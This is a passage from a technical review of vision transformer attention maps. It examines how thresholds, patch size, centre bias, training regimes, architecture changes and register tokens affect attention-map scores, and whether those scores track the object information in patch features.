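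Differences in threshold make published tables hard to compare. Naseer and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 and obtained 29.2 for a supervised network of the same size as DINO's, close to the 27.3 the DINO paper reports for its supervised network. Their best small network, which had learned from a teacher trained on images with altered textures, reached 42.4, and they describe such networks as performing closer to DINO. DINO's 45.9 comes from a threshold of either 60% or 80%. Because the two papers used different thresholds, and possibly different rules for choosing a head, the 3.5-point gap between 42.4 and 45.9 has no clear meaning. A curve of scores over many thresholds would be more informative than a score at any one threshold.

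Patch size also limits the score. If a square object is 80 pixels wide and its edges run through the middle of 16-pixel patches, a mask made of whole patches must either miss part of the object or include some background, and the best possible mask scores 0.73. With 8-pixel patches, the edges would fall exactly between patches and the score could reach 1.00. DINO's scores did not improve with smaller patches, so patch size can't have been its main limitation, but comparisons between models with different patch sizes should account for this limit.

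A finer grid makes the maps look sharper even when it doesn't raise the scores, and the method of enlarging them also affects how they look. Eqxvision's *ViT* tutorial uses cubic interpolation, which turns the squares into smooth shapes that look more like the outline of an animal. The smoothness comes from the interpolation, as there is still only one weight per patch. A caption should therefore give the image size, patch size and interpolation method. It should also indicate whether all the panels share a colour scale, since separate scales hide how much the heads differ in how concentrated their attention is.

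### Which photographs, and where the object is

Hand-picked examples can show that a good attention map is possible, but not how often one occurs. For the extra maps in their appendix, Caron and colleagues drew images at random from the validation set of COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. None of these images had been used to train DINO. This is much better than picking attractive cases, but a page of images is still a small sample. If ten random images all have good maps, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

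Choosing images at random doesn't remove the bias that comes from photographers placing objects near the centre. Nozawa and colleagues averaged each head's map over the ImageNet validation images and found that the heads of an ordinary DINOv2 model mostly concentrated near the centre. The heads may follow objects, which in ImageNet are usually near the centre, or they may favour the centre whatever is there. The donut photograph hints at the second explanation, though one example can't settle the question. In the ordinary model, every head attended at least partly to the box behind the donuts, and the researchers suspect that this was because part of the box was visible in the middle of the picture.

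The retraining experiment also suggests that position in the image matters. One of its two losses trained the network to match a randomly placed box in the full image with a separate crop of that box. With this loss alone, the masks became more accurate near the edges of the image and less accurate in the centre, while overall accuracy barely changed.

A simple calculation shows how well a centre preference can score without any information about the image. Let the picture have sides of length 1 and contain a centred square object with sides of 0.5. A fixed central square with sides of 0.6 covers it completely, so the Jaccard score is

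$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.6^2} = \frac{0.25}{0.36} \approx 0.69$$

The score of the same fixed mask drops to 0.33 if the object moves sideways until it touches the edge of the picture, and to 0.17 if the object is in a corner.

On centred objects, a score of 0.65 would be well above an untrained network's 0.22 but still below that of a fixed central square. DINO's table includes untrained weights as a baseline but no central mask, so we can't tell from it whether the attention maps find each object or just match where objects usually are. A fixed square might not match DINO's score on PASCAL VOC12, where objects vary in size and position.

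The size and shape of the central mask are somewhat arbitrary, so a second control is useful: score each object against the map from a different photograph. If $M_i$ is the mask from image *i*'s attention, $G_i$ the hand-drawn mask and *J* the Jaccard score, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J(M_i, G_i) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} J(M_j, G_i)\right]$$

The borrowed maps preserve the usual location, size and shape of the head's attention and remove only its connection to the current image. If Δ is near zero, the head attends to roughly the same places in every image. A researcher who reports the best of six heads should also report the best of six borrowed maps, so that selection raises the control's score by a similar amount.

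### A fairer procedure

Most of these problems have ordinary statistical remedies. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside some annotated photographs as a development set, and use them to choose the head, the layer, the threshold and the size of the central mask. Allow each model the same search.
2. Freeze these choices, then score each model on photographs that played no part in them.
3. Publish the scores of all heads in the chosen layer, along with the score of the averaged map. If a best-per-image score appears at all, label it as one that uses the correct answer.
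4. Report the central mask and the borrowed maps beside the model, and give separate results for objects away from the centre.
5. Draw the example photographs at random, and show every head for at least a few of them on a common colour scale.
6. Give confidence intervals over images. Patches from one photograph aren't independent observations, so the calculation should resample whole photographs. To compare two models, it should use the difference between their scores on each photograph.

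Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across photographs. The 95% interval for the average is then about ±0.04 with 100 photographs, and about ±0.01, or 1 point, with the 1,449 in PASCAL VOC12. DINO's lead over the supervised network is far larger than that, but the 0.4 points by which MoCo-v2 beats DINO could easily be noise. These intervals also don't cover variation between training runs. A claim about a training regime, rather than one downloaded network, needs several networks trained from different random starting points, with the head chosen afresh for each.

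## Do attention maps differ between training regimes, and do better maps mean better object features?

Attention maps differ between training regimes, sometimes strikingly, but they are a poor guide to what a network's patch tokens contain. Networks trained with labels or captions have much worse last-layer maps than DINO, yet their patch tokens do about as well as DINO's on several tests involving objects. The differences between maps are also hard to attribute to the training regime, because changing the model's size, pooling step or attention formula can alter a map as much as changing the training objective does.

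### Six networks with one architecture

*Teaching Matters*, the main early comparison, examined six pretrained ViT-B/16 networks, one trained on ImageNet labels and the others with CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT. MoCo-v3 matches crops of the same image, as DINO does, but is also trained to distinguish them from crops of other images. BEiT fills in hidden patches, as MAE does, but predicts a code for each patch's content instead of its pixels.

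The researchers averaged every head's CLS map over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 50 classes. In the middle and late layers, the six networks fell into three groups:

- DINO and MoCo-v3 had blobs in the centre of the image. The researchers explain these by the fact that photographers tend to centre their subjects.
- MAE and BEiT had a wider variety of maps. They have to reconstruct every part of an image, so their late layers probably need to cover more of it.
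- The label-trained network and CLIP had a few bright spots with no apparent relation to the scene. In a single photograph, the same few patches were bright in nearly every head and layer from the middle of the network onwards, but in another photograph the spots were elsewhere.

The groups also differed in how far attention reached. In the last layers, every head of the first four networks attended across long distances, while MAE and BEiT still had both short-range and long-range heads. The researchers found the same difference in networks of other sizes and patch sizes.

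The best-head scores in the previous section come from PartImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs with annotated parts, and use the 60% threshold. They levelled off around layers 3 to 6, then dropped in the two networks trained with labels or captions. The best heads of MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT scored about as well as DINO's. Results on 5,000 COCO images were very similar, so the pattern is less likely to depend on ImageNet's centred subjects.

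The researchers conclude that all six networks have "a solid understanding of foreground/background separation by the middle layers". The scores support only the weaker claim that some head in each middle layer has a map that overlaps well with the foreground. The researchers had no central-mask control, and they used the correct outlines to choose the head.

The late drop is also hard to interpret, because a few bright spots can sharply lower a score even if the rest of the map follows the object. Suppose an object covers 49 of 196 patches, five background patches hold half of the attention weight, and the other half is spread evenly over the object. The 60% mask then contains those five patches and about ten of the object's, so the Jaccard score is 10/54, or 0.19, slightly below the 0.21 that an even map would get. Without the five spots, the same map would score 0.60. This seems to happen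 sometimes, since the researchers saw faint traces of the object alongside the spots in sample maps from some label-trained and CLIP networks.

Two further results show that learning from labels or captions doesn't always produce poor maps. In CLIP's final layer, the average attention of the patch tokens matched objects much better than in earlier layers, although the CLS token's attention did not. In an extended comparison of 20 networks, a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches had central blobs much like DINO's and far better late scores than CLIP with 16-pixel patches, even though both learned from captions with the same objective. The researchers suggest that the spots may be a sign of overfitting, which a network with only 49 patches would be less prone to, but they didn't test this.

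### The patch tokens of the same networks

*Teaching Matters* also tested what the patch tokens contain. In one test, the researchers averaged the patch tokens inside each of COCO's hand-drawn object outlines and sorted the averages into clusters. They measured cluster purity, the extent to which each cluster contained objects of a single category. The label-trained network and CLIP had by far the highest purity, followed by DINO and MoCo-v3. MAE and BEiT scored much lower.

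This is almost the reverse of what one would expect from the late maps. The two networks with the worst maps had the purest clusters, and MAE had good maps but poor clusters. However, the test supplies the correct outline and measures only whether the contents reveal a category. The network doesn't have to find the object or separate it from a neighbour, and training on category labels should directly improve its score. On parts of objects, such as heads and legs, the label-trained network still came first, but DINO and MoCo-v3 were close behind and ahead of CLIP.

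The researchers also used two tests that depend more on location, the DAVIS video test and a keypoint test. Like the test by Sunagad and colleagues, the keypoint test matches marked points between photographs. The table shows each network's best layer in both tests, along with the network's accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs by comparing their CLS tokens with those of labelled examples.

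| Network | Late CLS maps | DAVIS score (layer) | Keypoints matched, % (layer) | ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Scattered spots | 0.59 (8) | 28.6 (9) | 83.8 |
| CLIP | Scattered spots | 0.60 (9) | 30.7 (8) | 75.8 |
| DINO | Central blobs | 0.60 (12) | 28.3 (9) | 76.1 |
| MoCo-v3 | Central blobs | 0.61 (11) | 25.9 (9) | 71.6 |
| MAE | Varied | 0.54 (12) | 22.7 (11) | 45.2 |
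| BEiT | Varied | 0.58 (9) | 24.1 (8) | 26.8 |

On DAVIS, the label-trained network and CLIP score within 0.02 of DINO and MoCo-v3. Both should have done much worse if a network needed good CLS maps for its patch tokens to be able to follow an object's outline. CLIP also matches the most keypoints.

The label-trained network and CLIP do best on DAVIS in layers 8 and 9 and then decline, while DINO does best in layer 12, so comparing only the last layers would favour DINO. The decline also suggests that poor late maps have some relation to the patch tokens. The researchers hypothesise that the late layers of the label-trained network and CLIP no longer compute the structure of the scene and instead compute the final output. That could explain both the spots and the weaker tracking. It would also mean that a bad last-layer map is evidence about the last few layers, but not the whole network.

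### Better maps from training with labels

Two research groups got good maps from networks trained on labels by changing the network and keeping the objective the same. This suggests that learning from labels is not what causes poor maps.

Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, used an architecture called CRATE, in which every layer approximates a step towards maximising an explicit quantity:

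$$R(Z) - \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 - R^c(Z; U)$$

*Z* contains all the token vectors. *R* estimates how many bits it takes to encode them, so it is large when they are spread out. $R^c$ is the corresponding estimate after projecting them onto learned subspaces *U*, one per head, and $\lVert Z\rVert_0$ counts their non-zero entries. Each layer is designed to compress the tokens within each subspace and make them sparse, while keeping them spread out overall.

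This slightly changes the attention step, so that each head uses a single projection for its queries, keys and values. The CLS token therefore gives the most weight to patches that resemble it within that head's subspace. In an ordinary network, the CLS query can select patches that don't resemble the CLS token. CRATE also replaces the feed-forward network with a step that makes the vectors sparser.

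Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ordinary vision transformers on the same 14 million labelled images, with the same optimiser and number of passes through the data. They scored the CLS maps on PASCAL VOC12. They also tested the patch tokens on COCO with MaskCut, which repeatedly splits an image's patches into two groups so that similar patches stay together. The detection score for the resulting boxes ranges from 0 to 100.

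| Network | Training | Map score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/8 | Labels | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| CRATE-S/8 | Labels | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| ViT-S/8 | DINO | 27.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/8 | Labels | 19.2 | 0.4 |
| CRATE-B/8 | Labels | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/8 | DINO | 27.3 | 2.5 |

CRATE closes most of the gap in attention-map scores between label training and DINO at the smaller model size, and about half of it at the larger size. It closes a little under half of the gap in detection scores at both sizes, although all the detection scores are very low.

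The map scores are also lower than those in the DINO paper, where DINO's ViT-S/8 got 44.7 on the same photographs. The threshold is probably one reason, since the appendix describes keeping the top 60% of the patches instead of the patches that hold 60% of the weight. If an object covers a quarter of the image, a mask that covers 60% of the image can't score more than 0.42, even if it includes the whole object, and an uninformative map would get 0.21. This leaves little room for good maps to score higher than poor ones. Yu and colleagues also used the correct masks to choose the best head for each class.

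They then changed one component at a time. Replacing only the attention step of the ordinary ViT-S/8 raised the map score from 14.1 to 22.0, about four fifths of the way to CRATE's 23.9. But the detection score rose only from 0.0 to 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the full CRATE network in this experiment. The new attention step greatly improved the CLS token's map but made the patch tokens only slightly easier to sort into objects.

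A better map didn't mean a better classifier either. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CRATE-B reached 79.5% accuracy and ViT-B reached 85.8%. CRATE-B has 39 million parameters and ViT-B has 103 million, so some of the difference in their maps could also come from size.

Psomas, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues, in *Keep It SimPool*, left the layers alone and changed how the network summarises an image. In their method, SimPool, no CLS token passes through the network. After the last layer, SimPool averages the patch vectors, turns the average into a query *q* and each patch vector into a key, and computes one set of attention weights:

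$$a = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{K^\top q}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad u = \Big(\sum_i a_i\, v_i^{\gamma}\Big)^{1/\gamma}$$

The matrix *K* holds the keys, and $v_i$ is the vector of patch *i*, shifted so that no entry is negative. The summary *u* is an ordinary weighted average when γ = 1 and moves towards the largest values as γ grows. For transformers, Psomas and colleagues set γ to 1.25.

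The localisation score is how often a box drawn around the bright part of the attention map matches a hand-drawn box. On ImageNet, SimPool raised the score of a ViT-S trained with ImageNet labels from 53.6 to 64.4, above the 62.0 of a DINO-trained ViT-S with an ordinary CLS token. On photographs of birds, it raised the label-trained network's score from 63.1 to 77.9, still below DINO's 82.7. SimPool also improved DINO's scores, to 66.1 on ImageNet and 86.1 on birds. Part of the gain may arise because SimPool has a single head, so there is no need to choose or average heads to get a map.

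Psomas and colleagues also compared the attention map with the patch features of the same DINO-trained networks at two points in training. The table gives the percentage of PASCAL VOC12 images in which each method found an object. The first row uses boxes drawn from the attention map, and the second uses LOST, which finds an object from the similarities between patch features.

| Source of the box | CLS, epoch 20 | CLS, epoch 100 | SimPool, epoch 20 | SimPool, epoch 100 |
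|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 14.8 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Patch features | 56.6 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |

At epoch 20, using the CLS map located an object in one image in seven, while using the same network's patch features located one in more than half. By epoch 100, the map's score had doubled, but the patch features' score had risen by less than 3 points. Judging this network by its maps alone would therefore make it seem to have learned about objects much later than it did. Replacing the CLS token with SimPool then raised the map's score by 25 points and the patch features' score by less than 6. These results are some of the clearest evidence that a map can improve a great deal while the object information in the patches changes much less.

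### Maps from video, with no loss on the CLS token

*Siamese Masked Autoencoders* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that object-like maps can also arise when the objective doesn't act on the CLS token. Its network, SiamMAE, trains on pairs of frames from the same video, between 4 and 48 frames apart. The encoder receives the whole earlier frame but only 5% of the patches of the later one. A decoder predicts the missing pixels, using attention from the later frame to the earlier one. The easiest way to predict them is to work out where each part of the earlier frame has moved.

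The only loss is the error in the predicted pixels. Training can still shape the CLS map indirectly, because the CLS token uses the same query and key projections as the patch tokens. If these projections lead patch tokens to attend to similar ones, they may also produce an orderly map for the CLS token.

Gupta and colleagues show CLS maps from single heads in the last layer of a SiamMAE ViT-S/8, which closely follow the outlines of animals and people. They write that the maps "suggest that the model has learned the notion of object boundaries" from motion. But the figure has no overlap score, and it uses 720-pixel images with 8-pixel patches, a very fine grid. They attribute the maps to hiding far more of the later frame than of the earlier one, but the figure doesn't include maps from a network that hides both frames equally, which they would need to support this.

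The tests of patch tokens are much stronger evidence. On DAVIS, SiamMAE scores 62.0 with 16-pixel patches and 71.4 with 8-pixel patches, compared with 61.8 and 69.9 for DINO networks of the same size. In shorter training runs with the same encoder and decoder, hiding 95% of the later frame and none of the earlier one gave 58.1, while hiding 90% of both gave 51.4. The uneven masking therefore helps patch tokens follow objects. But SiamMAE was trained on video and DINO on ImageNet photographs, so SiamMAE's small lead could come from the data, the objective or both.

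### Training the heads to cover different regions

Nozawa and colleagues changed the maps directly in their head-specialisation experiment. For each training image, their program picks a random box and finds the five of the last layer's 16 heads that attend most to the area inside it. It switches off the other heads and scales up the outputs of the chosen five. An inside loss then trains the student's resulting output to match the teacher's output for a crop of the box. An outside loss trains the student's output from the heads that attend most to the rest of the image to match the teacher's output for a version with the box blanked out. Together, the two losses make up 10% of the crop-matching part of the training objective. The rest of DINOv2's training stays the same.

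The researchers trained four ViT-L/16 networks from scratch on ImageNet. The map score in this table is the overlap between the attention map, averaged over all heads, and hand-drawn masks. The object discovery score comes from applying LOST to patch features on PASCAL VOC07. The accuracy is for classifying ImageNet photographs by their nearest labelled examples.

| Training | Map score | Object discovery | ImageNet accuracy, % |
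|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 63.7 | 58.6 | 81.7 |
| With inside loss | 63.9 | 56.0 | 79.1 |
| With outside loss | 63.7 | 42.0 | 79.7 |
| With both | 67.3 | 61.6 | 80.3 |

The map score and object discovery can change separately. With the outside loss alone, the map score is the same as DINOv2's, but object discovery falls by almost 17 points. With both losses, the map and object discovery improve together, while accuracy falls by 1.4 points.

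The gain from using both losses also depends on the test. When a linear classifier assigned a category to each patch, the model with specialised heads scored slightly lower than ordinary DINOv2 on two datasets and slightly higher on a third, with differences of at most 1 point. The specialised heads made the object easier to pick out in the attention map, but they didn't consistently make the patch tokens more useful to a classifier.

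Nozawa and colleagues trained ordinary DINOv2 networks in two sizes with the same data and patch size, and the network with the better attention map scored lower on patch features. The smaller network, ViT-B, scored 68.3 for its map, against 63.7 for ViT-L. When a linear classifier labelled the patches of PASCAL VOC images, however, ViT-B scored 66.8 and ViT-L scored 81.1. This classifier only has to name the category at each location, so its scores don't show which network is better at distinguishing individual objects.

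### Object-focused maps and reliance on the background

Some researchers also conclude from better maps that a network attending more to the object must rely less on the background. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) show photographs that an ordinary ViT-S/16 classifies correctly with high confidence while its map is bright on the background. They interpret these as cases of the network using shortcuts and propose a new attention formula to prevent them.

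The new formula starts from the ordinary softmax weights, $A^+$. It also computes a softmin, $A^-$, which is largest for the lowest scores, and subtracts it:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \max\!\left(A^+_{ij} - \alpha A^-_{ij},\ \epsilon\right)$$

The network learns the strength α, which starts at 1, and ε is a tiny positive number. The last step divides each row by its sum. In the toy zebra picture from the first section, the body had 59% of the weight and the legs had 22%, with the rest on the sky, the tree and the CLS token. With α = 1, the new formula gives 79% to the body, 21% to the legs and almost nothing to the rest.

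This looks like better attention to the object, but the formula contains no information about objects. For a given set of scores, the softmin can be computed from the ordinary weights alone:

$$A^-_{ij} = \frac{1/A^+_{ij}}{\sum_k 1/A^+_{ik}}$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for every patch in the row, so a patch with a larger ordinary weight loses less. For positive α, the subtraction cannot move a patch ahead of one that had more weight before. If the tree had the highest score, the formula would sharpen attention on the tree. Any real shift from background to object must come from what the network learns while training with the formula.

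van der Wal and colleagues trained networks with and without the formula on ImageNet and measured the share of each map's weight that fell on the object. When they kept only the brightest areas, the new network's share was more than 25 percentage points higher. These aren't raw CLS maps, though. They come from CheferCam, a method that combines attention with gradients. The researchers also trained separate networks with a CLS token to make the maps, while the classifiers whose accuracy they report use the average of the patch tokens. The map and the accuracy therefore belong to different networks.

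They used Waterbirds to test how much the networks rely on the background. It contains pictures of water birds and land birds, with both kinds of bird on both water and land backgrounds. Most training pictures have the matching background. The table gives accuracy on the test pictures. DIFF-ViT is another network with a subtractive attention formula, and its maps fall between those of the other two.

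| Network | Water birds on water | Water birds on land | Land birds on land | Land birds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 87.0 |
| DIFF-ViT-S/16 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 87.2 |
| With inhibition | 89.2 | 83.8 | 94.6 | 88.8 |

The ordinary network loses 8.0 points on water birds and 7.2 on land birds when the background is wrong. With inhibition, the losses are 5.4 and 5.8. This is some improvement, and the three networks rank in the order we would expect from their maps. But most of the background's effect remains, even though the maps change a lot. In a second architecture, DeiT-S, inhibition reduced the loss on water birds from 10.3 to 7.4 points but increased it on land birds from 7.3 to 8.0.

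A detection experiment in the same paper fits the claim less well. The researchers used the networks as the first stage of an object detector and pasted COCO objects onto unusual backgrounds, such as volcanoes and glaciers. The ordinary detector's score fell from 38.2 to 37.5, while the detector with inhibition stayed at 38.6. The DIFF version also held steady, at 37.7, even though it put the smallest share of its attention on objects (39.4%, compared with 42.5% for the ordinary detector). The paper attributes the DIFF version's stability to a lower performance ceiling.

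SimPool's results raise a similar problem. Psomas and colleagues tested their label-trained networks on the altered photographs from *Noise or Signal*. One version blacks out the object, leaving its silhouette and the background. Accuracy on these images was 37.2% with the CLS token and 42.8% with SimPool, so the network with much better maps was also better at classifying images without the object's interior, perhaps from the silhouette or the background.

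A more direct test compares accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on the same objects on random backgrounds. Accuracy fell by 11.7 points on random backgrounds with the CLS token and by 10.9 with SimPool. For the DINO-trained networks, it fell by 9.4 and 7.5 points. In both cases, the network with better maps relied slightly less on the background, but the reduction was much smaller than expected from the improvement in the maps.

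### What has to match before the regime gets the credit

Nozawa and colleagues also scored the maps of four public networks in the same way as their own. On ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn masks, DeiT III, which learned from labels, scored 38.2 and CLIP scored 47.1. DINOv2 scored 52.4, or 53.7 in a version with register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. This order is expected from earlier work, but the networks differ in much more than their training objective. DeiT III learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million images, CLIP from 400 million captioned images and DINOv2 from 142 million selected ones. DeiT III also uses 16-pixel patches, while the others use 14-pixel patches.

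The same paper contains enough results to show how large such effects can be within a single regime. All of these networks trained with DINOv2:

| Change | Map score before | Map score after |
|---|---|---|
| From Base to Large, public models with registers | 65.6 | 53.7 |
| From 142 million images and 14-pixel patches to ImageNet and 16-pixel patches, Large with registers | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Adding registers, Large trained on ImageNet | 51.9 | 63.7 |

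Each change moves the score by 10 to 12 points, about twice the gap between CLIP and DINOv2 without registers. Using the Large models also affects the comparison, since the public Base model with registers would have beaten CLIP by 18.5 points instead of 6.6. The objective may still matter, but we can't determine from the four scores how much of the difference it caused.

*Teaching Matters* controlled for more, since its six main networks had the same architecture, size, patch size and image resolution, but their training data still differed. The label-trained network was trained on the larger ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k, CLIP was trained on captioned images, and the other four were trained only on ImageNet-1k, without labels. The training images were also cropped and recoloured differently across networks. These differences could affect both the maps and the features.

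Resolution can affect scores more than the training regime does, even in tests of patch tokens. When the researchers tested on DAVIS with the ordinary 14 × 14 grid, the label-trained ViT-B/16 scored 0.34 and DINO scored 0.32. When they made the grid finer by enlarging the frames and processing them in separate tiles, the scores rose to 0.59 and 0.60, which put DINO slightly ahead. Using 8-pixel patches as well raised the scores to 0.68 and 0.73, roughly double the original ones.

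Comparisons between training regimes also have to use the same rule for choosing layers and heads. BEiT's best heads scored about as well as DINO's, but when the researchers displayed the first head of the last layer, BEiT's maps did not follow the objects.

Accuracy is harder to equalise. The networks in *Teaching Matters* range from 26.8% to 83.8% on ImageNet, so a difference in their maps might reflect how much they have learned about images in general. Stopping the better network early would match the accuracies, but it would also change the maps, as the SimPool table shows for DINO between epochs 20 and 100. Saving each network at many points in training and plotting its map score against its accuracy would be more informative. The training regime is the most likely explanation if the map scores of two regimes still differ at every level of accuracy when the images, architecture and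 resolution are the same and each regime has been run several times.

CRATE and SimPool come closer to this standard than the comparisons between regimes do, because each was trained on the same images and with the same objective as its baseline. They show that changing the architecture or the pooling can change a map even when the regime stays the same. An equally controlled test of the regime would change only the objective and keep the network and images the same.

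## Why do some models attend strongly to empty background?

*Teaching Matters* found bright, scattered spots in the attention maps of networks trained with labels or captions. Similar spots appear in the larger versions of DINOv2, which is trained with neither. The spots often fall on plain sky or a blank wall and can be brighter than the object. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab et al., 2023) traced them to a small group of patch tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as the rest.

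### Long vectors on uninformative patches

Darcet and colleagues measured the norm, or vector length, of each patch token at the output of ViT-g, DINOv2's largest model. Most norms were between 0 and 100, but a separate group was far higher. The researchers set a cutoff of 150 by eye, and 2.37% of tokens exceeded it, or about six of the 256 patches in a 224-pixel image. The original DINO had no such group.

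In ViT-g, the high-norm tokens emerge around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. They tend to occur on patches whose embeddings, before the first layer, closely resemble those of their four neighbours, so the network loses little if it discards what such a patch shows.

To find out what these tokens contain, the researchers trained linear probes on them. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a given piece of information from a frozen network's vectors. For the classification tests in the last three rows, the probe received only one token per photograph.

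| Test on DINOv2 ViT-g | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch position correct, % | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Average distance from true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Error in reconstructing pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class correct, % | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft model correct, % | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Bird species correct, % | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |

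A high-norm token holds less information about its own patch than an ordinary token does, and much more about the whole image. One such token, usually from an uninformative area, is enough to identify the aircraft in 79% of photographs. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information.

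"Vision Transformers Need Registers" does not fully determine which parts of training cause strong attention to empty background. MAE has no such artefacts, perhaps because its loss acts only on patches, which makes collecting global information less useful. But DINO's loss acts on the CLS token and its attention maps are clean too, so a global objective can't be the whole explanation.

### Register tokens

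If the network needs storage, it could have some outside the image. Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, learned vectors that take part in attention like any other token and are discarded at the end. They trained DeiT-III (which learns from labels), OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), and DINOv2 from scratch, each with and without four registers.

Adding registers eliminated the high-norm patch tokens and made the attention maps much cleaner. In DINOv2, one register was enough to remove the visible spots. That register also stored the information previously held in the high-norm tokens. A probe identified aircraft from it with 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% from the tokens it replaced.

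The next table shows the scores without and with registers. For segmentation, a linear classifier predicts the category at each location in the ADE20K scenes. Lower depth error is better. Object discovery is the percentage of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which LOST finds an object from the patch features.

| Network | Segmentation | Depth error | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
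| OpenCLIP | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

In DINOv2, registers improve object discovery by 20 points but segmentation by only 1.3. The discovery method, LOST, probably explains much of this difference. It links patches with similar features and starts from the patch with the fewest links, assuming that an object covers less of the image than the background does. A background patch with unusual features also has few links, so a handful of high-norm tokens can make LOST start in the background. The segmentation classifier labels each patch separately, so six bad patches out of 256 affect its results much less.

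The other patches seem to have kept their local information even without registers. When Darcet and colleagues probed only the tokens with ordinary norms, they could read the correct position from 66.3% of them without registers and 65.8% with registers. Pixel reconstruction was also almost unchanged.

### Moving the spots to an untrained token

Retraining a large model to add registers is expensive. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to add a register to a model that has already been trained. They tracked the largest patch norm through the layers of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and saw it jump after the feed-forward network in layer 6. Immediately afterwards, the CLS token's attention began to concentrate on single patches. Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 had consistently large activations on the high-norm patches.

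Their method finds such neurons automatically:

1. Locate the high-norm patches in a set of images.
2. Average each feed-forward neuron's activation over those patches, looking only at layers up to the point where the high norms appear.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages. The researchers kept 10 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and 45 in DINOv2 ViT-L/14.

To move the high norms, they copy each neuron's largest activation to a token of their choice and set that neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen token then becomes the high-norm token and draws the attention. They could even arrange the spots in the shape of a heart. The same procedure with randomly chosen neurons does not move the high norms, so these neurons control where the spots appear.

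If the target is an extra token initialized to zeros, the spots disappear from the image. This untrained register also picks up global information. A probe on it classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, the same as a probe on the original high-norm tokens, compared with 73.3% for a probe on a central patch token.

Jiang and colleagues also used the method to test whether a high-norm token loses its local contents. CLIP often misclassifies an object with the name of something else written on it, and such attacks succeeded on 50.5% of the test images. When the researchers moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5%. Painting over the writing with its average colour reduced it to 7.6%. Making a patch's token high-norm therefore hid the patch's contents about as well as removing them from the photograph.

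Another experiment complicates the idea that these tokens serve as memory. Setting the neurons to zero without moving their activations reduced OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. The researchers then gave each attention head a fixed key and value, averaged from the untrained register over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. The network needed something to attend to, but for this task it could be the same for every image. The probes show that high-norm tokens contain information about the image, but not that the network depends on it.

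### Clean maps and useful patches

Jiang and colleagues scored the averaged CLS maps and the patch features of the same networks. The map score measures how much the maps overlap with hand-drawn masks on ImageNet photographs. The other two scores use the same benchmarks as before.

| Network | Map score | Object discovery | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 38.3 | 32.2 | 48.2 |
| With trained registers | 33.9 | 56.2 | 49.1 |
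| With an untrained register | 38.9 | 53.8 | 49.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 30.8 | 40.2 |
| With an untrained register | 40.0 | 30.9 | 40.3 |

In OpenCLIP, the untrained register improves the map by 5.3 points but leaves the patch features almost unchanged. In DINOv2, it raises the object discovery score by more than 21 points and the map score by less than one. Cleaning a map is evidently a separate effect from improving the patch features. Darcet and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's value projection already filters out the high-norm tokens. Their LOST test on OpenCLIP uses the values, which is probably why its features gain little.

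DINOv2's maps score lower with trained registers, even though they look cleaner and more of their pixels are correct (91.4%, up from 87.6%). The models with and without registers come from separate training runs, so registers may not be the only cause. The direction of the change also depends on the scoring method, since Nozawa and colleagues measured a small gain from registers in the public Large models.

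The cleanness of an attention map is not a reliable guide to the quality of a model's features. In Darcet and colleagues' tests, DINOv2 without registers scored 46.6 on segmentation despite having spots all over its maps, while DeiT-III with registers had clean maps and scored 39.1.

Removing the high norms may also leave the underlying problem in place. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared each final patch token with the final CLS token and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside a box around the object. For a label-trained vision transformer, that patch was inside the box in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. OpenCLIP's figure fell from 39.8% to 37.6% with registers. DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, reached only 45.3%, while a label-trained convolutional network reached 68.4%.

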